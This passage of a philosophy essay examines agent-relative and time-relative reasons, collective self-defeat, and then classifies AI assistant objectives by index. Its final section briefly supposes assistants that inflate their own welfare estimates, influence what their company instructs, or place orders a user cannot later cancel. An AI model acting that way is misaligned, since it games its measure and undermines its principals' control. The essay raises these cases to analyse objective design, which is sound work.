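The appeal might seem to threaten ordinary morality as well as egoism, because a parent's principle "I should give special weight to the interests of my children" contains "my" but no "now". Parfit replies that the principle doesn't need a "now", because her children could not exist without being her children. If a relation can end, the moral rule does include a time. A doctor has special obligations to the people who are now his patients, but not to former patients who have gone to another doctor.

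This defence of parental duties seems to protect the self-interest theory too. Nadia could not exist without being Nadia, so her special concern for herself does not need a "now" either. Parfit could answer that the self-interest theory omits a different "now", because it counts her future good equally with her present good. But good parents do the same for their children, and Parfit himself allows that someone's concern for the people he loves may give equal weight to all parts of their lives. So if "now" must apply to the good a person seeks, and not only to the people for whom she seeks it, ordinary parental duties fail his test. If "now" need apply only to the people, the self-interest theory can pass, at least when it does not measure her interests by her desires. Desires are more like patients, since they can be hers at one time and not at another. The appeal is strongest against a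 desire-based self-interest theory, which is the version Parfit asks his readers to assume.

Hammerton objects to the appeal with the case in which all of Alfred's promises are to Marvin. If Alfred should then minimise his own promise-breaking to Marvin, his rule is agent-relative but time-neutral. One plausible rule of this kind would be enough to show that a mixed theory is not defective just because it is mixed. Hammerton's retraction of patient-relativity does not affect this objection, because the rule is still classified as agent-relative and time-neutral. But the case does not support a time-neutral rule if Alfred may leave the report unwritten only because Marvin would probably agree.

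### Compensation and the separateness of persons

The self-interest theorist can also argue that a difference between persons and times justifies treating them differently. Each of a person's later times will at some time be "now" for her, whereas other people will never be "me" for her. Parfit credits this objection to Robert Nozick and grants that it has some force. Sidgwick had relied on a similar thought when he called the distinction between one individual and another "real and fundamental".

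Brink (2010), in *Prospects for Temporal Neutrality*, develops this into a defence of the self-interest theory's mixed structure. Someone who endures an unpleasant visit to the dentist today is automatically compensated, because she is the one who later has healthier teeth. Someone who makes a sacrifice for another person is compensated only if that person happens to do something for her in return. According to Brink, this explains why it matters whose life a benefit falls in, but not when in that life it falls.

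A critic can try to repeat the argument within a life. Nadia today and Nadia at eighty are different parts of one person, and the earlier part gets nothing back for its sacrifice. Brink has several replies:

- Concern for each part of a life would still not support favouring the present. Just as a concern for each person can lead to equal shares, a concern for each part of a life would require some kind of fairness to the future parts.
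- If the parts are momentary, the idea of compensation doesn't apply to them, since they do not last long enough to act or to receive the benefits of earlier actions. Nor could a momentary part carry out a worthwhile project.
- If the parts are longer, it is unclear where each one begins and ends. Any moment belongs to indefinitely many overlapping segments, so there is no definite subject who has or has not received compensation.

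He compares the segments to the strands of a rope. They are real, but they overlap, and the most salient thing is the rope.

Someone might still object that a person whose life extends into the future is "not all there" when she acts, and so can't be the one who acts. Brink replies that a nation acts when its representatives act on behalf of the national interest, even though the whole population does not pass a law or start a war. Similarly, the present self can act as the representative of the whole person.

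Brink's argument gives the mixed structure a rationale, which is a good reply to the charge that it is arbitrary. It is less successful against the present-aim theory. Brink describes the fully relative rival as the view that an agent has reason to do only what promotes "his own present interest", but the present-aim theory bases reasons on what the agent now wants, which may be somebody else's good or something in the distant future. Parfit also doubts that "me-now" can have interests of its own. Nadia could accept that saving would compensate her and still prefer the film, just as somebody may rationally prefer to die saving several strangers, though nothing will compensate him. To show that she is irrational, one must show that rationality requires her to care more about her own good over her whole life than about anything else. Parfit denies this on other grounds, since he thinks that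 wanting to create something beautiful or to make a discovery is no less rational than wanting one's own life to go well.

### Persons as series of moments

Parfit offers some evidence, based on consistency, that a person's relation to herself at other times resembles her relation to other people. Nobody can rationally hold two contradictory beliefs at once, but two people can rationally hold one each, and one person can rationally hold them at different times. Similarly, nobody can rationally prefer X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X all at once, but one person can rationally hold the first preference on Monday, the second on Tuesday and the third on Wednesday, just as three people could each hold one of them.

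Brian Hedden extended this idea in *Reasons without Persons* (2015) into a general view called time-slice rationality. A time-slice is a person as she is at one moment. Hedden claims that all requirements of rationality concern the attitudes a person has at a single time, so no basic requirement links her beliefs on Tuesday with her beliefs on Monday. He also claims that her beliefs about what she thought at other times bear on what she should think now in the same way as her beliefs about what other people think. If Nadia finds an old diary in which she predicted that her film would fail, she should give the entry the same weight as a prediction by someone else who was equally well informed and equally reliable.

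Puzzles about personal identity are part of Hedden's motivation. Suppose a person splits into two people, each of whom seems to remember the earlier life. It may be hard to say which of them, if either, is the original, but Hedden thinks that what each should now believe doesn't depend on the answer. Such cases give a better reason for treating persons and times alike than the grammar of "I" and "now" does. If it doesn't matter to rationality whether an earlier thinker was me, my own past beliefs should have the same status as a stranger's.

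But time-slice rationality does not by itself settle the dispute about Nadia. It concerns how attitudes should fit together, and a person at a moment can care about her film, her old age or the strangers. It does rule out the self-interest theorist's argument that prudence is just consistency over time. Brink's objection that momentary selves cannot act is weaker against Hedden than against someone who assigns each momentary self its own interests, because a person can have a belief or a preference at a moment without completing any action in that moment.

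### People, times and places as locations of value

Theories other than egoism also treat persons and times differently. In *Neutrality and the Relations between Different Possible Locations of the Good*, Temkin (2019) sets aside special relations and duties and asks whether an impartial judge should be neutral between people, times and places. He assumes that space and time are separate, as in physics before relativity.

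Temkin supposes that our civilisation will last another thousand years. In one scenario, three other civilisations exist in distant galaxies during the same thousand years, and beyond the fourth galaxy there is only empty space. In the other, the three civilisations exist one after another, each beginning when the previous one has died out, and after four thousand years there is nothing ever again. The same number of beings flourish to the same extent in both scenarios. Temkin is hardly troubled by the empty space, but the empty future troubles him greatly, and he thinks we should make significant sacrifices to prevent that future. Similarly, he considers two pills, each of which would give us flourishing lives of 120 years. The red pill would prevent us from populating any more planets, and the blue pill would prevent anyone from living after the next three centuries. He sees little or no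 objection to the red pill and very strong objections to the blue one.

Temkin makes the later civilisations wholly unrelated to ours, so these reactions can't be explained by our hope that later people will carry on our projects. He grants that his view may be indefensible and that the examples are not an argument for it, but they suggest that many people would need some persuading before they treated times and places alike.

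His case for putting people before times is more formal. Imagine an outcome in which the population grows for ever. On the first day one person has a good day and two have bad ones. Each day after that, everyone already alive has a good day, but twice as many new people come into existence and have a bad one. Everybody lives for a hundred years. A second outcome has the same people, but their good and bad days are swapped. Compared day by day, the second outcome is better, because on every day the people having a good day outnumber those having a bad one by two to one. Compared person by person, the first is better, because nobody has more than one bad day in a hundred years, whereas in the second nobody has more than one good day.

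Temkin thinks, plausibly, that the first outcome is clearly better. The day-by-day comparison leaves out that the bad day and the thousands of good days belong to the same person, which is how Brink explains compensation. The verdict therefore depends on how much personal identity matters. Temkin notes that Campbell has constructed cases in which, on some reductionist theories of identity, comparing times gives the better answer.

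In another of Temkin's infinite cases, exactly one person lives at each time and at each place in each of two outcomes, and different people exist in the two outcomes. At every time, the person living then is better off in one outcome, but at every place, the person living there is better off in the other. Temkin prefers the outcome that is better at every time. He does not always rank people above times, though. He thinks it may be good in itself for many periods to contain flourishing lives, apart from any benefit to the people living in them, and that this can sometimes take priority.

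These judgments count against a general rule that people, times and places must matter equally. They do not directly refute Parfit, because they are not relative to anybody's position. Temkin wants past as well as future periods to be full of flourishing life, and he could hold the same view in another century. A theory can thus be neutral about who the evaluator is and when they live, and still give people, times and places different roles in what it values. Parfit's demand for equal treatment concerns the agent's own position, and his only support for it is the formal analogy and the cases in which someone's desires or values change.

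## Whether the kinds of relativity are one phenomenon

Parfit's demand that a theory treat "I" and "now" alike has more force if agent-relativity and time-relativity are the same kind of thing. There are four main views on whether they are, and on which other kinds of relativity belong with them.

The simplest view is that all kinds of relativity are alike because they share a logical form. Hammerton was close to this view in 2016, when he introduced patient-relativity as a third distinction alongside those for agents and times. Anyone who thinks the general schema is a complete account of relativity could still hold it.

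By 2020 Hammerton had come to think that relativity always concerns the position of whoever acts or judges, meaning who they are, when and where they are, and which world they are in. On this view, relativity to agents, times, places and worlds is all of one kind. He has retracted his earlier view that relativity to patients is of the same kind.

A more radical view is that the evaluator is the only index. Hammerton doesn't hold this view, but he suggests in one footnote that "evaluator-relativity" may be a better name than "agent-relativity", and in another that relativity based on an evaluator's connection with patients belongs in the same category. One could add that "now" and "here" are just the evaluator's time and place.

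Pettit's *Non-Consequentialism and Universalizability* (2000) gives an argument that leads in this direction. Suppose a pacifist thinks it right for her to refrain from violence. Moral judgments apply to anyone in the same circumstances, so she must think it right for everybody else too. According to Pettit, judging an act right gives the judge a reason to prefer that it be done. So the pacifist has a reason to prefer that each person refrain, and if threatening violence would make many others give it up, a threat may be the best way to satisfy that preference. To avoid that conclusion, she has to treat "right" like "prudent". She can then agree that refraining is right relative to you without having any reason to want you to refrain, just as she can agree that saving is prudent for you without having any reason to want you to save.

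Cullity's bystander already thinks this way, believing that a woman must not torture A but hoping for the outcome with fewer tortures. Pettit dislikes the phrase "evaluator-relativity" because it may suggest that the same claim can be true for one person and false for another. He means that "right" has different truth-conditions when different people use it, though everyone can agree whether a given person's claim is true.

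Finally, the kinds of relativity might share a form but have unrelated grounds. Jörg Löschke raises a similar worry about agent-relative reasons alone, but it could extend to every index.

### Does the same schema apply?

The schema fits agents, times and worlds. It fits places only in principle, and it fits patients only if duties owed to a particular person need their own outer variable.

But the schema also fits rules that nobody would put in this family. Consider the rule "For all agents x, times t and legal systems s, x must at t under s act such that [x breaks no law of s]." Someone with two passports may be subject to two legal systems at once, so s can vary while x and t stay the same, and the rule gives her different aims under each. By the general definition, the rule is relative to legal systems. A defender of the single-form view could reply that a legal system isn't a position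 from which anyone acts or judges. That seems right, but the schema does not contain the idea of a position, so a defender who gives this reply concedes that form is not enough.

The connection between a position and what it affects also varies. A constraint on killing depends on whether the evaluator *is* the killer. Hammerton points out that someone may rightly rank her mother's drowning as worse than a stranger's even though she does nothing in either outcome. Here the connection is kinship. For pain, it matters whether the pain comes before or after the time of evaluation. In the population example, it matters who exists in the evaluator's world. The position view can allow for all these connections because it doesn't specify how position matters.

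Time is harder to fit into the view that there is only one index. If the evaluator is a person who lasts for eighty years, a ranking indexed to her doesn't change as she gets older, so the index cannot represent time-relativity. It can do so only if the evaluator is a person at a moment, like one of Lewis's stages. There is then one index instead of two, but the question remains whether different stages of the same person have different rankings. Pettit leaves the same choice open in a footnote. He discusses theories that require a person to realise some pattern, such as non-violence, over her life, and mentions a stricter version that requires it at each time, even if she then realises it less well overall. Merging the indices therefore does not settle whether Raskolnikov may kill today.

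### Do the same things justify them?

Two rules can have the same form for different reasons. Philosophers usually explain a mother's duty to her son by their relationship, so she is part of the explanation. Kamm explains the constraint on killing by the victim's status. Hammerton (2022), in *The fundamental divisions in ethics*, quotes Kamm as saying that an agent-neutral value, the inviolability of persons, "lies at the base even of an agent-relative duty". That value is the same for everyone, and the killer need not be part of the explanation, but the resulting rule gives each person a different aim.

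In *Agent-Relative Reasons and Normative Force*, Löschke (2020) begins with three kinds of agent-relative reason that most writers have accepted since Nagel, which come from relationships, personal projects and deontological restrictions. He considers the worry that these have nothing in common. Relationships and projects give a person reasons to do things, whereas restrictions give her reasons not to do things. Relationships and projects sometimes permit and sometimes require her to give special weight to her own life, while restrictions require her to give special weight to her own actions. He answers that in every case it matters that the relationship, project or action is *mine*.

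This is a reasonable answer to what the three have in common, but "mine" refers to a different relation in each case. A project is mine because I took it up, and I can usually drop it. A child can be mine regardless of what I now want. A killing is mine because I do it, and if Kamm is right, that is not the deepest reason why I must not do it.

Löschke's own account explains how "mine" matters. He rejects the view that it only motivates people, since a father who feels no urge to save his son still has a duty to save him. He also rejects the view that agent-relative reasons apply to one person and agent-neutral reasons to everybody, because a reason could apply to everybody except one person. And if people only have reasons to do what they can do, nobody in the United States now has a reason to pull a child out of a lake in South Korea, so on this view no reason would be neutral. The corresponding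 view about time fails too. The child can be saved for only a few minutes, so the reason to save the child lasts only that long, and it would count as time-relative even if it belonged to a completely time-neutral theory.

He concludes that the distinction concerns the normative force that a reason can have for different agents. For example, everyone beside the lake has a reason to save the boy, but it might require his father to take greater risks. In another paper he explains agent-relative reasons as second-order responses to value. When a father saves his son, he responds properly to something of value, and this response is itself valuable from anybody's point of view. The father's agent-relative reason is a reason to respond properly to the value of his own response.

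The two accounts differ in how easily they extend to time. A reason can clearly have more force at one time than at another, and defenders of time-relative constraints could say that Sita's promise to Chang gives her a stronger reason on the day it falls due. The second-order account is harder to extend. If Sita's keeping a promise is valuable, keeping one tomorrow seems just as valuable as keeping one today, so something else must explain why today's comes first.

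Even time-relative rules have different grounds. A promise falls due at a particular time, so a duty to keep promises naturally refers to one. A duty not to kill is not tied to a particular time in this way, and people who think that Raskolnikov must not kill today usually appeal to today's victim. They may add that a person can act only in the present, but this is equally true of someone who follows a time-neutral rule. The rule about trapped miners seems to rest on urgency. The wish that one's pain be over does not involve duties, and world-relative rankings depend on a view about whose interests count.

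Sen's work suggests a common ground for the kinds of relativity. Hammerton reports Sen's view that who we are, and where and when we are, matter morally and bear on how we ought to evaluate the world. This is probably the best defence of the position view, but it is too general to explain which relative rules are true. It supports relativity to place as much as to time, yet Carla has no good reason to prefer the rescue of a child in Lisbon just because she is there herself. The most plausible view of justification is therefore that the grounds are unrelated, even among rules relative to the same index.

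### Two parents

The kinds of relativity might still have similar effects. If a rule gives different aims to people in different positions, those aims can conflict, and everybody may do worse by following the rule.

Parfit describes cases in which two parents cannot communicate. Suppose Leila and Petra can each give her own child a benefit of 1 or the other's child a benefit of 2. The first number in each cell is what Leila's child gets, and the second is what Petra's child gets:

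| | Petra helps her own child | Petra helps Leila's child |
|---|---|---|
| **Leila helps her own child** | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| **Leila helps Petra's child** | 0, 3 | 2, 2 |

If Petra helps her own child, Leila's child gets 1 if Leila also helps her own and 0 if Leila helps Petra's. If Petra helps Leila's child, Leila's child gets 3 if Leila also helps her and 2 if Leila helps Petra's. So whatever Petra does, Leila's child does better if Leila helps her, and the same is true of Petra and her child. But if both women help their own children, each child gets 1, and each would have got 2 if the women had helped each other's children.

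Parfit calls a theory directly collectively self-defeating if it is certain that, when everyone successfully follows it, the aims it gives each person are worse achieved than if no one had. The mothers make no mistake, and neither is selfish. Under an agent-neutral theory that required both to benefit children as much as possible, each should help the other's child, and they would have no conflict.

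The dilemma arises even if the outcome isn't all that matters. Parfit considers parents who want to benefit their children *themselves*. Each can either enable herself to give her child something or enable the other parent to give hers somewhat more. If each enables herself, both will again end up able to give less. He also mentions lawyers who put their clients first, governments that put their citizens first, and poor fishermen who must feed their children from a declining stock.

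Constraints can have the same effect. In a case from *Non-Compliance Shouldn't Be Better*, Charlie and Debbie will each freely kill three children unless somebody intervenes. Each has a drug that would prevent one of their own killings or two of the other person's, depending on who takes it. If both aim to minimise their own killings, each will take their own drug and kill two children. If they swapped drugs, each would kill only one.

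In *Agent-relative consequentialism and collective self-defeat*, Hammerton (2020) argues that the problem of a theory making universal wrongdoing preferable is essentially Parfit's problem of collective self-defeat. The two are equivalent if a person morally ought to prefer an outcome exactly when it better achieves the aims her theory gives her. Some deontologists reject this condition because they think a person must not kill one to save five, but ought to prefer that the five live. Their theory can be self-defeating in Parfit's sense without ever making universal wrongdoing preferable.

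Reasons based on relationships and reasons based on constraints have different justifications but the same effect on people who follow them. Parfit attributes this effect to people giving priority, and says it makes no difference whether they give it to themselves or to others.

### One person at several times

Parfit thinks that relativity to times produces the same problem within one life. According to the present-aim theory, he says, it is best at each time not to waste energy on being tidy, but never being tidy causes him to achieve less at each time. He regards his dilemmas between people and between times as special cases of what he calls Reason-Relativity Dilemmas. If reasons are relative to agents, I can have a reason to do what you have a reason to undo, and if they are relative to times, I can have a reason to do now what I shall later have a reason to undo.

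A numerical example shows where the comparison fails. Suppose a man has a spare hour each day from Monday to Friday. He can spend it on that day's aims, which advances them by 1 unit, or on tidying up, which advances the next day's aims by 2.

| | Mon | Tue | Wed | Thu | Fri |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Never tidies** | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Always tidies** | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Tidying is better overall, by 8 to 5, but worse for the person's Monday self. Leila and Petra would both gain if both changed their behaviour, whereas the Monday self makes a sacrifice, and nothing done later in the week can compensate that self. Parfit notices this gap and adds that the person's untidiness may frustrate what he tried to achieve earlier. On Friday, for instance, he might lose a letter that he wrote on Monday. This answer works only because some of his aims on Monday concern what happens later.

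Fullhart's *Embracing self-defeat in normative theory* (2023) gives a dilemma of this kind, adapted from Hedden and originally from Parfit. A Russian nobleman aged twenty is fervently left-wing but knows that he will be equally right-wing by middle age. He will inherit $100,000 at sixty. He can sign a binding contract now to give half of it to left-wing causes, and at sixty he can give half to right-wing causes. At both ages, he would rather give to neither side than to both, since the gifts would cancel out. But at twenty he does best by signing, whatever he does later, and at sixty he does best by giving, whatever he did earlier. So if he follows the present-aim theory at both ages, he gives to both.

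The order of time also affects what each side can do about the conflict. Parfit's dilemmas assume that one person's choice doesn't influence the other's, so he stipulates that the parents can't communicate. If they could, either might make the first promise, and if they met often, either might punish the other for breaking it. The nobleman at twenty can argue with his later self, shape him by forming habits, or bind him by signing contracts. At sixty he knows what he did at twenty, but he can't bargain with the young man or reward him for holding back.

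Time-relative constraints fit the comparison even less well. Such a constraint gives Raskolnikov, at each moment, the aim that he does not kill *at that moment*. If he obeys it today, he fully achieves today's aim, and nothing he does next week can change that. Obeying today may make later aims impossible to achieve, but it does not set back today's. So if he obeys throughout any series of moments, he fully achieves the earliest aim, and obeying can never leave his aims at every moment worse achieved. Other people can affect whether an agent kills, but her future self cannot affect whether she has already killed. A constraint can therefore be self-defeating, in Parfit's sense, between people but not between times.

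Worlds produce no conflict of this kind. The ten people who may create ten others would rank the options differently in the smaller and larger worlds, but only one of those worlds will be actual. No one acts in the other, and nothing done in the actual world helps or hinders the aims people would have had there. Gustafsson's agent, who stops so as not to create Bob later, comes closest to such a conflict. She does worse by her own ranking because she foresees using a different one if she goes on. But because she stops, she never adopts that ranking, so the conflict she avoids is with someone she might have been.

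Patients and non-acting evaluators do not have the problem either. Alfred's colleagues have competing claims on him, but he alone must decide between them. A small child may hope that her mother will be saved instead of a stranger, while the stranger's child hopes for the opposite, but if neither child can do anything, they can't make things worse by acting on their preferences. Location-relative rules would set the people of Lisbon against the people of Lima if anyone had reason to accept them. The effect thus separates acting from merely evaluating, and worlds from agents and times, so it does not support the position view as Hammerton states it.

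### Parfit's repair

Parfit thinks that being collectively self-defeating doesn't refute a theory about what is rational for an individual, because such a theory isn't meant to succeed at the collective level. But he thinks common-sense morality should be revised. Where following it would be self-defeating, people should ideally all do what better achieves the aims it gives each of them. Under this revision, Leila and Petra should each help the other's child.

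Another rule covers cases in which some people will not cooperate. As Hammerton states it, each person should do her part if at least k people will do theirs, where k is the number at which each of them does better than if nobody had cooperated. With two parents, k is 2, so Leila should help Petra's child if Petra will help hers, but not otherwise, since her own child would get nothing without Petra's help.

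A consequentialist can't add rules, because the theory's only requirement is to maximise the good. Hammerton instead changes the rankings so that, in such cases, the outcome in which everybody cooperates ranks highest relative to each person. So Leila must rank the outcome in which both children get 2 above the one in which hers gets 3 and Petra's gets 0. This solves the problem, but it is hard to say that the ranking still simply expresses her special concern for her child.

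In *Relativized Rankings*, Hammerton admits that the solution feels a bit ad hoc. He also sees why someone might prefer a completely agent-neutral theory, which would not need it. In the paper on self-defeat he gives three replies to the complaint:

- Making a small revision to answer a serious objection is legitimate, especially in a theory that already contains many different principles.
- Parfit offers a deeper reason for the revision, which is that people wrongly consider only the effects of single acts and overlook what they do together.
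- Several critics, including Kieran Setiya, think that common-sense morality already avoids these cases, and then it needs no revision. Parfit made a significant concession to them in 1986.

Adams (1989), in *Should Ethics Be More Impersonal?*, also disputes Parfit's claim that common-sense morality "fails in its own terms".

Fullhart defends self-defeating theories without revising them. He distinguishes what each person should do, taking the other's choice as given, from what the two should do together. Leila and Petra should each help their own child, but the better pair of acts is the one in which each helps the other's child. These answers are consistent because they compare different options. He argues that only the answer about each person can guide action, since no one can choose for somebody else. In his example, 100,000 people under a dictatorship could overthrow it if they all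 removed their bracelets at once, but anyone who removes one alone will be tortured and executed. Each should keep the bracelet on, because somebody will surely be too afraid to remove theirs.

Parfit's rule would give the same answer about the bracelets, since too few people will take part. The two views differ when Leila knows that Petra will help her child. By Parfit's rule, Leila should help Petra's child too, and both children get 2. On Fullhart's view, if Leila's theory still requires her to do as well as she can for her own child, she should choose the option that gives her child 3. Parfit's answer seems closer to common sense, because Leila would otherwise be exploiting Petra's restraint. But most people would probably explain this by fairness, which is a reason to revise the simple aim that Parfit gives parents and doesn't prove that a self-defeating theory is false.

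Fullhart also applies his argument to one person over time. A lazy teenager will get a car if he finishes 1,000 summer chores, but he knows he will almost certainly give up. He should go tubing on the lake, although doing all the chores would be better for him than doing none. The comparison with other people works well here, because predictions about what one will do later can limit one's options now in the same way as predictions about what others will do.

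### "Moral civil war"

Hammerton quotes Pettit's broader complaint that agent-relative theories lead to a "moral civil war", in which each person must advance a cause that falls particularly to her. Pettit says that when such theories apply to everybody, people no longer share a view of what is good or right. They share only "a common structure", as parents do when each favours a different child.

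Hammerton replies that the conflicts are more limited than this suggests, since Jones must recognise that Smith acts rightly in saving his own son, and must not manipulate him into doing otherwise. He agrees with Pettit that agent-neutral theories have an attractive harmony, but thinks mutual respect prevents much of the conflict.

This is a good answer to the worry that people would constantly sabotage one another, but it does not help Leila and Petra, who respect each other completely and still leave both children with less. Pettit's objection and Parfit's therefore need separate answers.

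The reply is also weaker when applied to times. According to Hammerton, Pettit's objection extends to different time-slices of one person, but common sense does not forbid people to manipulate their future selves as it forbids them to manipulate others. Someone who hides his cigarettes or hands a friend his car keys before drinking is usually acting sensibly, even though he makes it harder for his later self to do what he will then want. The nobleman's contract may be foolish, but signing it wouldn't wrong anybody in the way that tricking another man into giving away $50,000 would. So if people have different aims at different times, morality offers less protection against conflict between those aims.

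### The neutral/relative division in ethics

*The fundamental divisions in ethics* gives the distinction a much larger role. Textbooks commonly divide moral theories into consequentialism, deontology (which emphasises duties and constraints) and virtue ethics (which emphasises character). Hammerton instead proposes three independent divisions: whether a theory is neutral or relative, which moral properties it takes to explain the others (normative priority), and whether it always permits people to bring about the most desirable outcome.

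The division between agent-neutral and agent-relative theories does not match the textbook division into consequentialism, deontology and virtue ethics. Consequentialism can be agent-relative, as Sen showed. Virtue ethics is usually agent-relative but could be neutral if it gave everyone the aim that everybody live virtuously. Deontology may have to be agent-relative, but other theories can be too.

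Separating relativity from priority also makes sense of Kamm's view. Hammerton classifies her theory with classical utilitarianism on priority, because both explain right action by something good, but the two theories fall on opposite sides of the relativity division. If the two divisions are independent, we should not expect rules that share a relative form to share a justification.

He treats relativity to agents, times and worlds as "a family of related distinctions that work in a similar way". He gives two reasons why the distinctions matter. Some common-sense judgments, such as those about constraints and special duties, are available only to relative theories. Neutral theories also give everyone the same moral outlook, which Parfit and Pettit, but not Sen, consider an advantage.

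These reasons don't apply equally to every kind of relativity. One relative rule is enough to make a theory relative, so a theory whose only relative rule was the one about trapped miners would count. But under that theory everybody alive in the same week would have the same aims, so Leila's and Petra's aims could not conflict, and neither could have a special duty to her own child.

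## How to classify an AI objective with several indices

The instruction "do what my user now thinks best" refers to an agent, a user, a time and a judge. AI companies' documents about how they want their systems to behave contain a lot of wording of this kind, because a company has to specify whose instructions count and when. The general definition of relativity to an index covers such wording just as it covers rules about promises and killing. The companies and researchers discussed below don't use that definition, so the classifications of their objectives are inferences from it.

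### The procedure

1. Write the objective in canonical form, for every agent x and time t, even if only one system will ever have it. If one thinks of a single system, "my user" looks like somebody's name.
2. Replace each word whose reference depends on who is acting, when, or by whose judgment. "My" becomes "x's" and "current" becomes "at t". After "as judged by", fill in a judge, who may be a named person, a person described in terms of x and t, or everybody.
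3. For each letter inside the brackets, ask whether a quantifier outside them binds it or one inside does. For each remaining noun, ask whether it is a fixed name or a description that hides a letter.
4. Try to reword the brackets so that the outer letters disappear. The objective is relative to the indices whose letters remain.

One can check the result by asking whether the brackets describe the same state of affairs for two systems at the same moment, and then whether they do for one system at two moments.

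The second step often takes the most work, because short objectives leave out the words this step is supposed to replace. "Be helpful" omits whom to help, and "maximise reward" omits whose reward and over what period. Filling in these details differently can put the same objective in different classes.

### Five objectives

Here is the most natural reading of each objective, with an invented company, Acme, in the second:

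| Objective | Inside the brackets | Agent | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximise everyone's welfare | everyone's welfare is as great as possible | Neutral | Neutral |
| Follow Acme's instructions | x complies at t with the instructions Acme has in force at t | Relative | Relative |
| Promote my user's welfare | the person who is x's user at t has as much welfare as possible | Relative | Relative |
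| Promote what my user now judges best | what x's user at t judges best at t comes about | Relative | Relative |
| Get high reward in this episode | x's reward in the episode x is in at t is as high as possible | Relative | Relative |

The last four objectives fall in the same class but would lead to very different behaviour. Each also has a similar reading that belongs in another class, and the choice of reading has practical effects.

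Maximising everyone's welfare is a neutral objective with respect to agents and times, but it is easy to make it relative by accident. If "everyone" means everyone alive at t, the objective becomes time-relative, like the rule about trapped miners. Another risk arises because a system has to rely on its own estimates of welfare. If the estimates are only its means of pursuing the aim, they stay outside the brackets, and two systems with different estimates still share an ultimate aim. But if the objective is to maximise the welfare that *x estimates*, then x is inside the brackets, and the system could achieve its aim by inflating its estimates. OpenAI does not give its models the objective of maximising everyone's welfare. It treats benefiting humanity as the company's goal, not as one for its models to pursue autonomously.

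In the second objective, "Acme" is a fixed name, so it makes nothing relative. The relativity to agents comes from "follow", because an assistant follows an instruction by complying with it *itself*, as a person obeys "do not tell lies" by not lying. Suppose an assistant could get two other assistants to comply with Acme's instructions by ignoring one of those instructions itself. Under the objective in the table, it must not do so, but it should if the brackets contained only "Acme's instructions are carried out".

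The time in this objective also matters. If the aim were for x to comply with as large a share as possible of all the instructions Acme ever gives, the assistant would have a reason to influence what Acme asks for, since it could comply with a larger share if the instructions were easier. An assistant whose aim at t concerns only its conduct at t has no such reason, because the instructions in force at t already exist. If somebody sold a copy of the assistant to Acme's rival, "Acme" would still refer to Acme, but "the company that operates me" would refer to the rival.

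The meaning of "my user's welfare" depends on when somebody counts as a user. Suppose a tutoring program has a fixed daily amount of computing and teaches Wen in the morning and Tomas in the afternoon. On the reading in the table, the program should use as much computing on Wen as will benefit her, even if Tomas would gain more from it later. If the brackets instead refer to everyone who is x's user at *some* time, the objective is still agent-relative but no longer time-relative, and the program should keep some computing for Tomas.

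In the fourth objective, the user's judgment can change. Suppose that on Monday Wen thinks it best to sell her shares on Friday, and her assistant expects her to change her mind on Wednesday. On Monday the assistant aims for her to sell, because that is what she judges best on Monday. So it has a reason to place an order that she can't cancel, much as the nobleman at twenty has a reason to sign his contract. If the brackets instead read "at every time t′, x does what its user judges best at t′", with the time variable inside, the assistant would have a reason to let her cancel the order. But it would also have a reason to steer Wen towards judgments that are easy to act on, so neither reading is likely to give designers everything they want.

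The objective is not evaluator-relative in Sen's sense, even though it depends on the user's judgment. An auditor who thinks Wen's plan is foolish can still agree that the objective requires the assistant to carry it out. Wen's judgment appears in the brackets only as a fact about her.

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) models a game in which one person and one robot receive the same reward. The reward depends on a parameter that represents what the person wants. She knows its value, and the robot has to learn it, for instance by watching her. The parameter stays fixed, so the robot's information about its aim can change but the aim itself does not. In canonical form the parameter works like a name. With one robot and one person, it makes no difference whether the robot serves *this* person or *its* person, but the two readings give different aims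 once a second robot and a second person join the game.

The fifth objective comes from reinforcement learning, in which a system makes many separate attempts at tasks, called episodes, and receives a reward for how well it does. "This episode" becomes "the episode x is in at t", so the aim stays the same throughout an episode and changes when the next one begins. A system with this aim never has a reason to accept a lower reward in the current episode for a higher one in a later episode. A system that aimed at its total reward over all its episodes would have such a reason, and its objective would be agent-relative but time-neutral. If the objective were only that the recorded reward for a particular episode, say number 4,012, be high, every system would have the same aim at every time.

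### Whether "my principal" needs its own index

A principal is the person or body on whose behalf an agent acts. Companies usually list several. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, recognises three kinds: itself, the operators who build products with its models, and the end users. OpenAI's models likewise receive instructions from OpenAI, developers and users. An objective that mentions a principal may therefore seem to need a third outer variable, p, next to x and t.

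For a person deciding what to do, "here" needs no index of its own, because the agent and the time determine the place. The same is usually true of "my principal", because the assistant and the time determine which company's product it is running in and who is talking to it. We can write u(x,t) for the user of assistant x at time t and o(x,t) for its operator, without an outer variable for principals.

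Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct is a good test because it mixes names with descriptions. As Revell (2026), in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*, reports, the draft has 37 pages and is meant to guide the development of models from 2027. Hennis (2026), in *Microsoft's AI Code Of Conduct Puts You Second*, describes its chain of command, in which the code ranks first, operators' policies second and users' preferences third. In canonical form the chain looks roughly like this:

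For all agents x and times t, x must at t act such that [x complies with the code at t; x complies with o(x,t)'s policies at t as far as the code allows; and x satisfies u(x,t)'s preferences at t as far as both allow]

"The code" is a name if it means this particular document. If it means whatever version Microsoft has in force, it depends implicitly on the time t, as "the Supreme Leader" does. The other two parts depend on x and t. Microsoft also restricts who can be a principal. According to Hennis, web pages, files, tool outputs and messages from other AI systems have no authority by default, so an assistant doesn't acquire a new principal just by reading a new instruction.

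### An agent with two users at once

The argument that the principal needs no index works only if u(x,t) has one value. Suppose Wen and Tomas share an assistant in a group chat and have $10,000 to spend. Wen wants to spend it on advertising and Tomas on staff. "My user" then has two values, Wen and Tomas, for the same agent and time.

One way to handle this is to let U(x,t) be the *set* of x's users at t. The condition in the brackets is then, for example, that the total welfare of the people in U(x,t) is as great as possible. Wen and Tomas become values of an inner variable, and the objective is still relative to agents and times. But it must also specify how to combine the users' interests. Adding them up, giving priority to the worse off and taking a vote produce different objectives, and the phrase "my users' welfare" doesn't specify which one is meant.

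Another way is to give the users an outer variable, as with duties owed to a particular person. The objective becomes: for all agents x, times t and people y, if y is x's user at t, x owes it to y to promote y's welfare. This treats the principal as a real index. But the assistant then has one aim for Wen and another for Tomas, and still has only $10,000. Like Alfred with his six colleagues, it needs a further rule to decide. The principal is therefore an index only of what the assistant owes.

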